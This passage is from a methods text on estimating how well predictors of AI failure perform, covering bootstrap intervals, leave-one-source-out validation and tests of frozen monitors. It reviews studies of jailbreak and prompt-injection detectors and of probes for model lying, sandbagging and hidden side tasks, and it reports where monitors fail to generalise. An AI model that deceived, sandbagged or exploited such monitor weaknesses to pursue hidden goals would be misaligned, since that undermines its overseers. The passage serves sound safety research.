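The paper reports good coverage for both in simulations, but later simulations by Park and Lee were less favourable. With 600 records and 60 features, nominal 95% location-shifted intervals contained the true AUC in 5% of simulations when the signal was fairly strong, and in none when it was weak. Doubling both the records and the features did not improve coverage, because the intervals became narrower but were still centred on the wrong value.

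Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, identify another problem. Both intervals reflect uncertainty about the average performance of the training procedure, whereas a team usually wants to know about the predictor it will deploy. They derive an interval for that predictor which needs no extra training. For each resample b, the team computes

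apparent AUC − (AUC on resample b − AUC on the original records)

and takes percentiles of the results. If the optimism in the middle 95% of resamples runs from 0.05 to 0.19, an apparent AUC of 0.98 gives an interval from 0.79 to 0.93.

This approximates a nested method that re-estimates the optimism inside each resample. With the 1,000 outer and 100 inner resamples that Takano and colleagues used, the nested method takes over 100,000 training runs. With one event per feature, the quicker method's interval for the AUC was 77% as wide as the nested method's, compared with 96% at 40 events per feature, so it is too narrow where failures are scarcest. The theory behind both methods covers only unpenalized logistic regression with a fixed number of features.

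For the AUC, the methods gave similar coverage when there were many events. They differ much more for the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when a model's predicted probabilities are too extreme. On data from 2,188 heart-attack patients, the corrected slope was 0.901. The nested interval ran from 0.755 to 1.053, but the location-shifted interval had no width, with both ends at 0.901. This happens because logistic regression without a penalty always has a slope of exactly 1 on its own training records, so the apparent slope is the same in every resample.

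For penalised logistic regression, Park and Lee offer a confidence interval for the fitted model's true error that requires no resampling. It uses a formula to approximate how each record's score would change if the record were left out of training. In repeated samples of 100 to 1,700 patients, with 6 or 18 features, the 95% intervals contained the true error 94.8% to 96.1% of the time. The error is measured by log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, so the interval does not directly apply to the AUC or the true-positive rate.

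### Resampling whole sources

Like the cross-validation intervals, all these methods treat the records as independent, so they are overconfident when records from the same source resemble each other. Resampling single records also makes the out-of-bag test too easy. A resample of 96 records will nearly always include some from each of the larger sources, so most out-of-bag records come from a source the predictor was trained on.

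The team can resample sources instead. It draws six times from its six sources, with replacement, and takes every record from each source drawn. If it draws a source twice, all of that source's records appear twice. The variation between resamples then reflects differences between sources, which is the relevant uncertainty if the next failures will come from a new source.

With only six sources, however, the interval is poor. Each source is missing from about a third of the resamples, since (5/6)⁶ = 0.33, and a typical resample contains only four distinct sources. Suppose a finished predictor catches 18 of the 20 failures from the largest source and 18 of the 28 from the others. Its overall true-positive rate is 75%, but the rate is likely to be near 64% in any resample that omits the largest source. The interval therefore depends heavily on how often that one source is drawn.

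Six sources are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval, even with equal weights and well-behaved scores. If the team averages six source scores, the bootstrap understates the standard error of that average by about 9%, because it measures spread as if the six were the whole population. A percentile interval also extends only roughly 1.96 standard errors each way, when it should extend 2.57 for six values. If the source scores are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true average only about 87% of the time.

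The team's unequal sources make the problem worse, because its 48 failures come in groups of 20, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2. If failures from the same source were near copies of one another, a score averaged over all 48 would be about as uncertain as one from 3.8 equal sources (48² / (20² + 10² + 8² + 5² + 3² + 2²)). Drawing more resamples does not help, because six sources allow only 462 different combinations. The team should report the score for each source alongside any interval.

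### Duplicates, missing failures and zero width

If the team tunes a penalty by eight-fold cross-validation within each resample, copies of the same record can land in different folds. With the team's 96 draws, about 59% of the held-out records would have an exact copy in the training folds. This rewards memorisation, so the search favours penalties that are too weak. Jiang and Simon describe the same leak in a method that averages leave-one-out scores over resamples, and they found that the method underestimates the error. The team can prevent the leak by putting all copies of a record in the same fold, or by fixing the penalty in advance.

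If a collection has 300 records and three are failures, about 5% of resamples contain no failures, so the team can't train a classifier on them. Drawing failures and ordinary records separately keeps the number of failures at three, but 11% of resamples then contain one failure repeated three times. Another 22% contain all three different failures, which leaves none for the out-of-bag test.

Training can also break down when there are more failures than this. An unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution if a linear boundary separates the two groups perfectly, and the repeated records in a resample make separation more likely. In one of Park and Lee's tests, with 170 hospital patients and 34 features, 49% of the refits failed. Harrell's correction, computed from the refits that succeeded, overestimated the AUC by 0.076 on average. With 1,700 patients, the error was 0.001. A team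 should report how many refits failed, because the resamples that succeeded may not be typical.

**Intervals of zero width.** When a predictor catches every failure in a test, every resample gives the same true-positive rate, so the percentile interval has zero width, as does the interval from the usual formula. The percentile interval for the AUC also has zero width when every failure scores above every ordinary record. The bootstrap resamples only the records in the collection, so it cannot account for a kind of failure that the predictor would miss but the collection doesn't contain. For the true-positive rate, the team can use a Wilson or exact binomial interval instead.

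## Holding out whole sources when records differ

Cross-validation with random folds, like the bootstrap on single records, puts transcripts from the same source in both the training and test data, so it estimates how well a predictor does on more transcripts from sources the team already has. Often the team also needs to know how the predictor will do on a new customer, a new model or a new kind of attack, where it usually does worse.

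Suppose one agent caused all 20 failures in the invented team's largest source, each time by running the same clean-up command. With eight random folds, the predictor trains on 17 or 18 of these failures in each round, so it can detect the rest by recognising the command. That won't help it detect a different agent's failures. If a collection lacks matched ordinary transcripts like the team's, the predictor can detect failures just by recognising their source.

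### How much information grouped failures contain

If a predictor catches one failure from a source, it will probably catch similar failures from that source too. The team's 48 failures therefore contain less information than 48 unrelated ones. Let n be the number of failures, m the number per source, and r the correlation between the results (caught or missed) for two failures from the same source. The effective sample size is

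n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With 48 failures, an average of eight per source and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is

48 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 48 / 3.1, or about 15

A true-positive rate measured on these 48 failures is therefore about as uncertain as one measured on 15 unrelated failures. For a rate of 75%, the 90% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 if all 48 failures were unrelated.

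The formula assumes groups of equal size, so it is only approximate here. A common adjustment replaces m with an average that weights each source by its size. For groups of 20, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2, that average is 12.5, which lowers the effective sample size to about 11. The value of r is also a guess, because six sources are too few to estimate it well. As a rough comparison, the clustering that Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions (52% against 34%) implies a correlation of about 0.18 between consecutive sessions in a repository. That correlation concerns whether failures occur, not whether a predictor catches them.

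Collecting more failures from the same six sources soon stops helping. If r is 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 6 / 0.3, or 20, even with thousands of failures from each source. Each additional source raises that ceiling by about three.

### Leave-one-source-out

In leave-one-source-out cross-validation, each fold is a whole source. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Assign every record to a source before looking at any scores, and merge sources that share an incident, an agent or a test scenario.
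2. Set aside one source, including its ordinary records.
3. Choose the features, settings and threshold using only the other five sources, with an inner loop that also holds out one source at a time.
4. Train a predictor on the five sources and apply it once to the source that was set aside.
5. Record the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the AUC for that source.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other sources, then run the same procedure on all six to build the predictor for deployment.

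An inner loop with random folds would favour settings that help the predictor recognise sources, because those settings do well when every source appears in training. The team should also compute the AUC within each source, since scores from different predictors may be on different scales.

Here is an invented set of results, with the sources labelled A to F:

| Source held out | Failures left for training | Failures tested | Flagged | Pairs for the AUC |
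|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 20 | 15 | 400 |
| B | 38 | 10 | 6 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 7 | 64 |
| D | 43 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| E | 45 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| F | 46 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The six predictors flag 34 of the 48 failures, or 71%. Source F contributes very little to this estimate because it has only two failures and two ordinary transcripts. Without ties, its AUC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and random guessing has a one in six chance of a perfect score. If a predictor catches both failures, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate is 34% to 100%. The team should still hold F out as a separate source, because merging it with an unrelated one would hide a difference that might matter.

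Holding out source A removes 20 of the 48 failures, so a low score might reflect the smaller training set rather than the unfamiliar source. To check, the team can train a predictor on 28 failures drawn from all six sources and test it on the remaining failures from A. If it scores much higher than the predictor trained without A, the low score was probably due to the unfamiliar source.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

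*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much random folds inflate the measured performance of malicious-prompt detectors. The study used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 sources to hold out. The main predictor was a logistic regression on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

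Four language models gave these AUCs:

| Language model | Five-fold cross-validation | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs the predictor ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. An ordinary test set, where the AUC was 0.997, did not reveal the problem because its prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

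The averages combine very different results for individual datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful material, but the Llama predictor flagged 91% of AdvBench and only 43% of HarmBench when Fomin held each dataset out. Results for the same dataset also depended on the language model. The predictor using activations from Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool outputs, while the one using activations from Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

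For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared the predictor's accuracy on the test set with its accuracy when trained without that dataset. The gaps ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Part of a gap could reflect differences in the prompts, because the two accuracies were measured on different pools. For Mosscap, the dataset of password attacks, the test-set accuracy comes from 27,728 prompts and the other from 10,114.

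#### Whether the predictor recognised datasets

Of the 17 sources, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a predictor can label prompts from these eleven correctly just by recognising their source. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from. Using the same Llama activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Its accuracy reached 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, few of them active at once.

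Accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels when the predictor had not been trained on the dataset, so single-label datasets don't explain the whole gap.

Nor does easy recognition prove that the predictor relied on it. To look for such reliance, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full predictor with its weight after removing one dataset from training. The retention score is the lowest ratio across all the datasets:

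retention = minimum over datasets of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature with a score near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin classified features scoring below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 (28%) among the 50 most heavily weighted autoencoder features for Llama-3.1-8B. The share depends on the cutoff, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

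#### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how each changed accuracy on held-out datasets:

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the features so that an adversary cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
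| Weight datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second remedy gives the best clue to why the problem is hard. Removing the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The dataset-identifying directions apparently also carry information about attacks, so deleting them removes that information too. A better version of one of these remedies might still work, because Fomin's tuning was not exhaustive and the adversarial method's results were unstable between runs.

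#### Limits of the study

Fomin acknowledges that the result depends on which datasets a study includes. If several of them use similar methods, holding out one leaves the others in training and makes the score too high. For example, when Fomin held out all the harmful requests together, instead of one dataset at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. If the datasets don't resemble real traffic, the score could be wrong in either direction. The test also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector, and it requires access to activations and a separate training run for every dataset.

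The held-out scores have other weaknesses. Fomin chose the layer and token position for the other models by their accuracy on held-out datasets, which may have slightly inflated those models' scores. An audit also found exact duplicates across the harmless datasets, so those sources were not completely new to the predictor. The overall AUC could instead be too low, because it pools scores from 17 predictors that may differ in scale. These problems probably don't explain gaps of 8 points or more, especially since accuracy within individual datasets also fell.

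### Deception probes on other kinds of deception

Probes for deception show even larger drops, although the labels in these studies are open to the doubts discussed earlier. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* uses three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. In one, a system prompt tells the model to give false answers to factual questions. The second contains roleplay, and the third comes from MASK, the honesty benchmark. The study trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all three. For Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the four models, the AUCs were:

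| Trained on | False answers | Roleplay | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.15 means the probe gives honest MASK responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones in 85% of pairs, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing its output would produce a good detector for MASK, but an operator couldn't know this without labelled MASK records. The study also retrained the probes at the best layer for the target dataset, in case they had failed because the best layer differs between datasets, but the average score did not rise.

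The probes may have detected the instruction to deceive. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe scored these cases about as high as successful lies, with AUCs of 0.998 and 1.000 for the 27B model. A cue from one kind of system prompt may be absent or reversed in a dataset that elicits lies another way.

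The same study reports that a change of style, such as asking the model to talk like a pirate, reduced the 27B probe to chance, with an average AUC of 0.485 over eight styles. When the training data included examples in four of the styles, the average on the other four was 0.983. But this second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without any extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four. Adding the styles therefore raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983, a useful gain but much smaller than a recovery from chance.

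In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from a roleplay dataset and tested it on three other datasets. The probe's AUC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when the model reported on its trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). When they compressed the activations to 100 dimensions and trained probes directly on each target dataset, the AUCs were between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

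They then looked for a subset of those dimensions on which a probe trained only on roleplay would transfer. When they used labels from the target dataset to guide the search, 8 to 15 dimensions were enough for the probe to reach 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. When a language model chose the dimensions from descriptions of the roleplay examples, without target labels, the probe reached 0.881 and 0.662. This suggests that the roleplay records contain a transferable signal, but that ordinary training on them gives too much weight to other patterns.

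Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found no useful transfer on average. A logistic regression averaged 0.47 across the four datasets and two layers, with scores ranging from 0.84 on a game in which the model must convince the user of something false to 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge. Another probe read the activations after the model had answered a question about whether its last response was deceptive. It averaged 0.41 when trained on other data and 0.93 when trained on half of each target dataset and tested on the other half. More complex probes did not close the gap.

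### Why some studies report near-perfect transfer

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports an AUC of 1.0 for a probe trained on lies about one topic and tested on lies about another. The data came from Qwen2.5-1.5B and included 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Every lie followed the same roleplay instruction, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction.

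Nyoma also tested transfer between three families of language models. Their activations have different dimensions, so to compare them, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. When the probe was trained on one family and tested on another, the AUC averaged 0.933. When it was trained on roleplay and tested on a bluffing game, or the reverse, the average was 0.873 within a family and 0.821 between families.

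Deceptive prompts were longer than honest ones, so Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to equalise the lengths. With this change, transfer scores were still 1.0 from English to four other languages and 0.87 to 0.90 between two of the model families. For pairs that included the third model, Phi-3, scores collapsed or reversed, in one case falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma could not tell whether the original score had depended on length or whether the filler had disrupted Phi-3.

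These results conflict with the others less than the headline figures suggest. Nyoma's most successful tests changed the topic or language but kept the same way of eliciting a lie. When the elicitation changed, the scores fell to a range that overlaps the better results of Yoo and Skapars. A team would conclude that the probe transfers perfectly if it counted each topic as a source, but not if it counted each way of eliciting lies as one.

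Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got high scores in much less similar settings. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families and tested them on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. Their strongest probes reached an AUC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, two collections of simulated tasks. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, respectively.

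Several features of the training data make simple shortcuts harder to learn:

- About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The assistant's earlier answer and its reply to the question can each be honest or deceptive, so a "Yes" is sometimes true and sometimes false.
- Exactly half of the transcripts contain a known falsehood, and the researchers controlled for length and number of messages.
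- No family contributes more than 8,000 transcripts, which prevents one setting from dominating.
- Where models generated their own lies, the researchers added text from other sources, so that the probe couldn't use the origin of the text as a clue.

The target was also narrower and easier to label. The researchers looked for statements that the model believes are false, and built the training data mostly from statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. Moustafa and colleagues, by contrast, tested lies that depend on what a particular model knows or has learned to conceal.

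It isn't clear which of these differences matters most. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used larger probes, much larger language models, and a score that compares the activations for "Yes" and "No" replies to the same question. Performance improved with more training transcripts, but every training set in that comparison drew equally on all 28 families, so the comparison doesn't show whether the variety of families was necessary. The test settings may also have influenced the method. On BashArena, the researchers asked the agent specifically about a hidden side task, because less specific questions caused false alarms in long episodes. An operator who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take couldn't choose such a question.

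Holding out one source also cannot reveal a shortcut that works in every source. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe to distinguish test prompts from real use. It classified as tests 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading dataset, 94% in a sandbagging dataset and 81% in a roleplay dataset. If a team takes its failures from such datasets and its ordinary records from real conversations, a predictor that detects artificial prompts will do well on every held-out source and badly on real deception. To guard against this, the team needs ordinary records from the same artificial settings, and eventually failures from real use.

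### Reporting the scores

The team should report each source's score with the number of failures behind it, because an average can hide a source where the predictor is useless. It should also identify the worst source, which in the invented results is source D, where the predictor flagged two of five failures. The 95% Wilson interval for D runs from 12% to 77%, and the lowest of several noisy scores is on average below the true value, just as the score of the best of several settings is on average too high. A low score on a source with hundreds of failures would be much stronger evidence of a real weakness.

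To say what might happen on a new source, the team can use a random-effects model, which treats the true scores of the sources as draws from a wider distribution. Let μ be the estimated average score, SE its standard error, and τ² the variance of the true scores between sources. The 95% prediction interval for a new source is

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for k sources. Some statisticians use k − 2, which gives a slightly wider interval. The confidence interval for the average omits τ² and shrinks towards zero width as the number of sources grows. The prediction interval does not, because new sources will still differ from one another.

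Fomin's six entirely malicious datasets make a good example, since they contain at least 400 prompts each and have little sampling error. The Llama predictor flagged 98.9%, 90.8%, 79.4%, 71.4%, 55.8% and 42.8% of them. Percentages cannot go above 100, so it is better to convert each share p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the results back at the end. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The six log-odds are 4.50, 2.29, 1.35, 0.91, 0.23 and −0.29. Their average is 1.50, which corresponds to 82%.
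2. Their variance is 2.96. Almost all of it comes from differences between datasets, so τ² is about 2.96.
3. The squared standard error of the average is 2.96 / 6, or 0.49.
4. With six sources, t is 2.57, so the margin is 2.57 × √(2.96 + 0.49), or 4.78.
5. The interval runs from −3.28 to 6.28 in log-odds, or from about 4% to 99.8%.

The confidence interval for the average runs from 42% to 96%. This evidence is not enough to tell whether the predictor would catch nearly all or nearly none of the attacks in a seventh dataset. The calculation also assumes that the log-odds follow a normal distribution and that the new dataset resembles a random draw from the same population, and six values are too few to confirm either assumption.

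The invented team faces the opposite problem. Its true-positive rates range from 40% to 100%, but the sources are so small that a single rate of 71% everywhere would often produce as much variation. The chi-squared statistic is 5.0, its expected value if the sources don't differ. The usual estimate of τ² would therefore be about zero, and the prediction interval would be barely wider than the confidence interval. But 48 failures are too few to show that the sources are alike. The log-odds for source F are infinite, so the team would need a model that works directly with the counts, such as a logistic regression with a random effect for each source. If τ² is still near zero, the team should show how the interval changes under larger values.

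Clinical researchers use the same approach and call it internal-external cross-validation. With patient data from ten hospitals, for example, they develop a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every hospital. They combine the ten results in a random-effects model and then fit the final prediction model to all the patients. As with other forms of cross-validation, the scores measure the performance of the method rather than that of the final model.

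Clinical researchers also check calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match observed ones. A model may rank patients well in a new hospital but predict a 10% risk of death where 20% die. Predictors of AI failure can have a similar problem. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely across held-out datasets, so a good AUC on a new source does not guarantee that the chosen threshold will work there. Adjusting the threshold on each test source before scoring the predictor would hide this problem.

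### One predictor or several

Pooling records from all the sources gives a predictor more failures to learn from, which is especially useful when each source has only a few. Source F has two failures, so pooling is the only realistic option there. Pooling works best when the same features accompany failure in every source. If a feature indicates failure in one source and normal behaviour in another, a pooled linear predictor has to rely on other features or compromise between the two. Training a separate predictor for each source avoids that conflict, but each one has fewer records and so overfits more.

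The team can test which effect is stronger. It could divide source A's 20 failures into five folds and train three predictors in each round: one on the 16 remaining failures from A, one on the 28 from the other sources, and one on all 44, each with matching ordinary records. If the predictor trained on all 44 does best on the held-out failures from A, pooling helps. If adding the other sources lowers the score, they probably contain conflicting patterns. With only 20 failures, the team can detect only a large difference.

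Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for separate probes for different kinds of deception. They fed simple factual statements to Gemma 2 9B as if the model had written them, and trained each probe to detect whether the accompanying system prompt called for honesty or for one particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. On ten other datasets, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a few labelled examples from three of those datasets, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

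That last figure overestimates what an operator would get, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the dataset it was tested on. To check how stable the choice was, they selected a probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other, where it ranked first of the 16 probes in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. In another test, they generated examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for a given kind beat the standard probe for 12 kinds, but was among the three best probes for only eight. Specialisation therefore seems to help, though less reliably than the average of 0.797 suggests.

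The experiment also doesn't test pooling, because each probe was trained on a single pair of prompts. A probe trained on all the kinds of deception together might have done as well as the specialised ones. The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues make this plausible, at least for large, carefully balanced collections.

False positives also add up across separate predictors. An operator often doesn't know which kind of failure to expect, so has to run several predictors and respond when any of them flags a case. If five predictors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are unrelated, together they flag 4.9% of ordinary cases. Keeping the combined rate at 1% requires stricter thresholds, which lower each predictor's true-positive rate.

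A compromise is to share the feature weights across sources but give each source its own constant or threshold. This needs far fewer failures than training a separate predictor for each source. It can correct for sources whose scores run high or low overall, but not for features that indicate higher risk in one source and lower risk in another. For a new source, the team has to start with the shared weights and a typical threshold, then adjust the threshold once it has labelled some records from that source.

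## Testing a frozen predictor on independent records

Cross-validation and the bootstrap, even with whole sources held out, mostly test predictors that the team trains and then discards. To learn how well the predictor it will deploy performs, the team has to freeze that predictor's features, weights and threshold and run it on independent records, which played no part in building it.

### Degrees of independence

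Test records can differ from the training records a little or a lot, and a good score supports a broader claim when the difference is larger:

| Test records | What is new | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of the collection, set aside at the start | The individual cases | The predictor has learned more than its training records |
| Cases from a later period | Users, tasks and software updates since training | It still works on the same system |
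| Cases from another organisation or task | The setting, the reporting channel and usually the labellers | It works outside the place where the team built it |
| Cases from another AI model | The system that misbehaves | It detects failures that do not depend on one model's habits |

A company that only wants to monitor its own agents will learn more from testing the predictor on its own transcripts from next month than on another company's. A low score on another company's records is also harder to interpret, because the labellers there may have used a different definition of failure.

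A team cannot test a probe unchanged on a second language model, because the probe's weights fit the activations of the first. If the team retrains the probe on the second model, the result supports a claim about the method but not about the frozen probe. A predictor that reads only text can run unchanged on transcripts from any model.

With 96 records, setting aside a random part for testing is usually a poor use of data. Suppose the team holds back 24 records, 12 of them failures, and the predictor catches nine of the 12. The 95% interval for its true-positive rate runs from 43% to 95%. The held-back records come from the same six sources as the rest, so the test measures much the same thing as cross-validation, but with a quarter of the failures. It also leaves only 36 failures for training instead of 48. The team could retrain on all 96 records afterwards, but the deployed predictor would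 then differ from the one it tested.

Resampling avoids both losses. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model*, a study of intravenous catheters that fail early, used all 340 patients from one centre to fit its model and 1,000 bootstrap resamples to validate it internally. It then tested the model on 145 patients from an independent centre, who had 48 failures between them. The study calls for caution because there were so few failures.

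Setting aside some records for a final test makes more sense than cross-validation when a person has shaped the predictor by judgement, for example by rewriting a prompt many times, because cross-validation cannot repeat that work for each fold.

### The protocol

The team could test its predictor as follows:

1. Freeze everything that affects a score. This includes the weights, the threshold, the constants used to rescale features, any prompt, and the version of the language model that supplies activations or judgements. Store a dated copy.
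2. Write down the measure and the passing score. For example, the predictor passes if the lower end of the 95% interval for its true-positive rate is above 70% and it flags no more than 1% of ordinary records.
3. Write down which cases will count, such as every session in March that meets certain criteria, and how to treat ambiguous ones.
4. Have people label the records without seeing the predictor's scores.
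5. Run the predictor once and report the result, whatever it is.

If a monitor uses a hosted language model, the provider can update the model without anyone on the team noticing. The monitor is then no longer frozen, even though its prompt and threshold are the same. Retraining a predictor on the new records also means it is no longer frozen. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) makes this point about medicine, where some researchers refit a model to new patients and call the result a validation.

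Blind labelling matters because many cases are open to interpretation. A labeller who knows that the predictor gave a transcript a score of 0.97 will look harder for misbehaviour and will probably find some. Labelling only the flagged cases causes an even larger error, because the true-positive rate then comes out at 100% however many failures the predictor missed. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of medical practice, describes the ideal as a study designed in advance that enrols new patients, applies the rule to all who qualify, and establishes the true outcome for each if possible. An AI team with millions of transcripts can't label them all, but it can label a random sample of the unflagged ones and weight the results to account for the sampling.

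### Repeated use of a test set

If the predictor fails, the team can reasonably study its mistakes to improve it. But the test records then become development data, so a second score on them is no longer independent evidence.

The same thing happens more slowly when the team sees only the scores, not the records. Suppose the team tests ten versions of its predictor on the same 20 failures and keeps the best. If each version's true catch rate is 75% and their results are independent, the best version will catch 17.8 of the 20 on average, or 89%, and there is a 62% chance that at least one will catch 18 or more. Versions of one predictor tend to make similar mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. But the team has still used the test set for tuning, because it chose a version based on the test scores.

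Prediction contests keep two test sets. On the contest website Kaggle, entrants see their score on a public set while they work and learn their score on a private set after the contest closes. Varoquaux compared the two scores in a contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, with 30 people in the public set and 28 in the private one. An entry's scores could differ by about 15 percentage points either way, so entrants who pick their final method by its public score are choosing largely by luck.

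Statisticians have proposed a "reusable holdout", which limits what each query reveals so that analysts can consult the same test records many times. Varoquaux notes that this method cannot overcome the noise of a small sample. A team with 20 test failures should plan to test its predictor on them only once.

### What a small test can show

If the test records are independent, the team can use the binomial distribution to calculate an exact confidence interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, for the frozen predictor's true-positive rate. The interval contains every rate reasonably compatible with the result.

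Suppose the predictor catches 18 of 20 new failures. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate p at which 18 or more catches would happen only 2.5% of the time:

190 p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20 p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

The lower end is p = 0.683. The upper end is 0.988, the rate at which 18 or fewer catches would happen 2.5% of the time. A measured rate of 90% is therefore compatible with true rates from about 68% to 99%.

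When the predictor misses nothing, the formula is simpler. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 failures this is 13.9%, so a perfect score still allows the predictor to miss about one failure in seven. The result is close to 3/n when n is large, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The same formula gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate when no ordinary record sets off an alarm:

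| Test result | What it allows at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 failures caught | True-positive rate of 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 caught | Miss rate up to 14% |
| 59 of 59 caught | Miss rate up to 5% |
| 299 of 299 caught | Miss rate up to 1% |
| No false alarm in 3,000 ordinary records | False-positive rate up to 0.1% |

Even 3,000 ordinary records may be too few. As calculated earlier, at a base rate of 0.01%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of the team's flags to be correct. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 33,000 ordinary records with no false alarms.

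All these figures assume the records are unrelated. If the 20 failures come from four incidents with five failures each, and results within an incident have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only about as much information as nine unrelated failures. Even if the predictor caught all 20, the result would be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 28%.

The team should also check beforehand whether a good predictor would be likely to pass. With 20 failures and the passing score in the protocol above, the predictor has to catch at least 19. One that truly catches 90% of failures would do that only 39% of the time. With 100 failures, the same predictor would have to catch at least 80 and would almost always succeed.

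A small test is better at identifying a bad predictor than at confirming a good one. If the predictor catches four of 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 6% to 44%, and the team can safely conclude that the true rate is below 70%.

### How many failures a test needs

Medical researchers have tried to set a minimum number of events for testing a predictor. In 2015, Collins and colleagues measured the performance of six published models that predict heart disease or diabetes on the records of more than two million British patients. They then drew samples with between 5 and 1,000 events, 10,000 at each size, to see how far the results strayed from those for the whole database. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Confidence intervals for the AUC (strictly, a version of it that accounts for the timing of events) reached their intended coverage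 only as the number of events approached 200.

In one review, just under half of external validation studies had fewer than 100 events. One study evaluated a model of deaths after chest surgery on 155 patients, of whom eight died, and reported an AUC of 0.95. Another had a single event and reported an AUC of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

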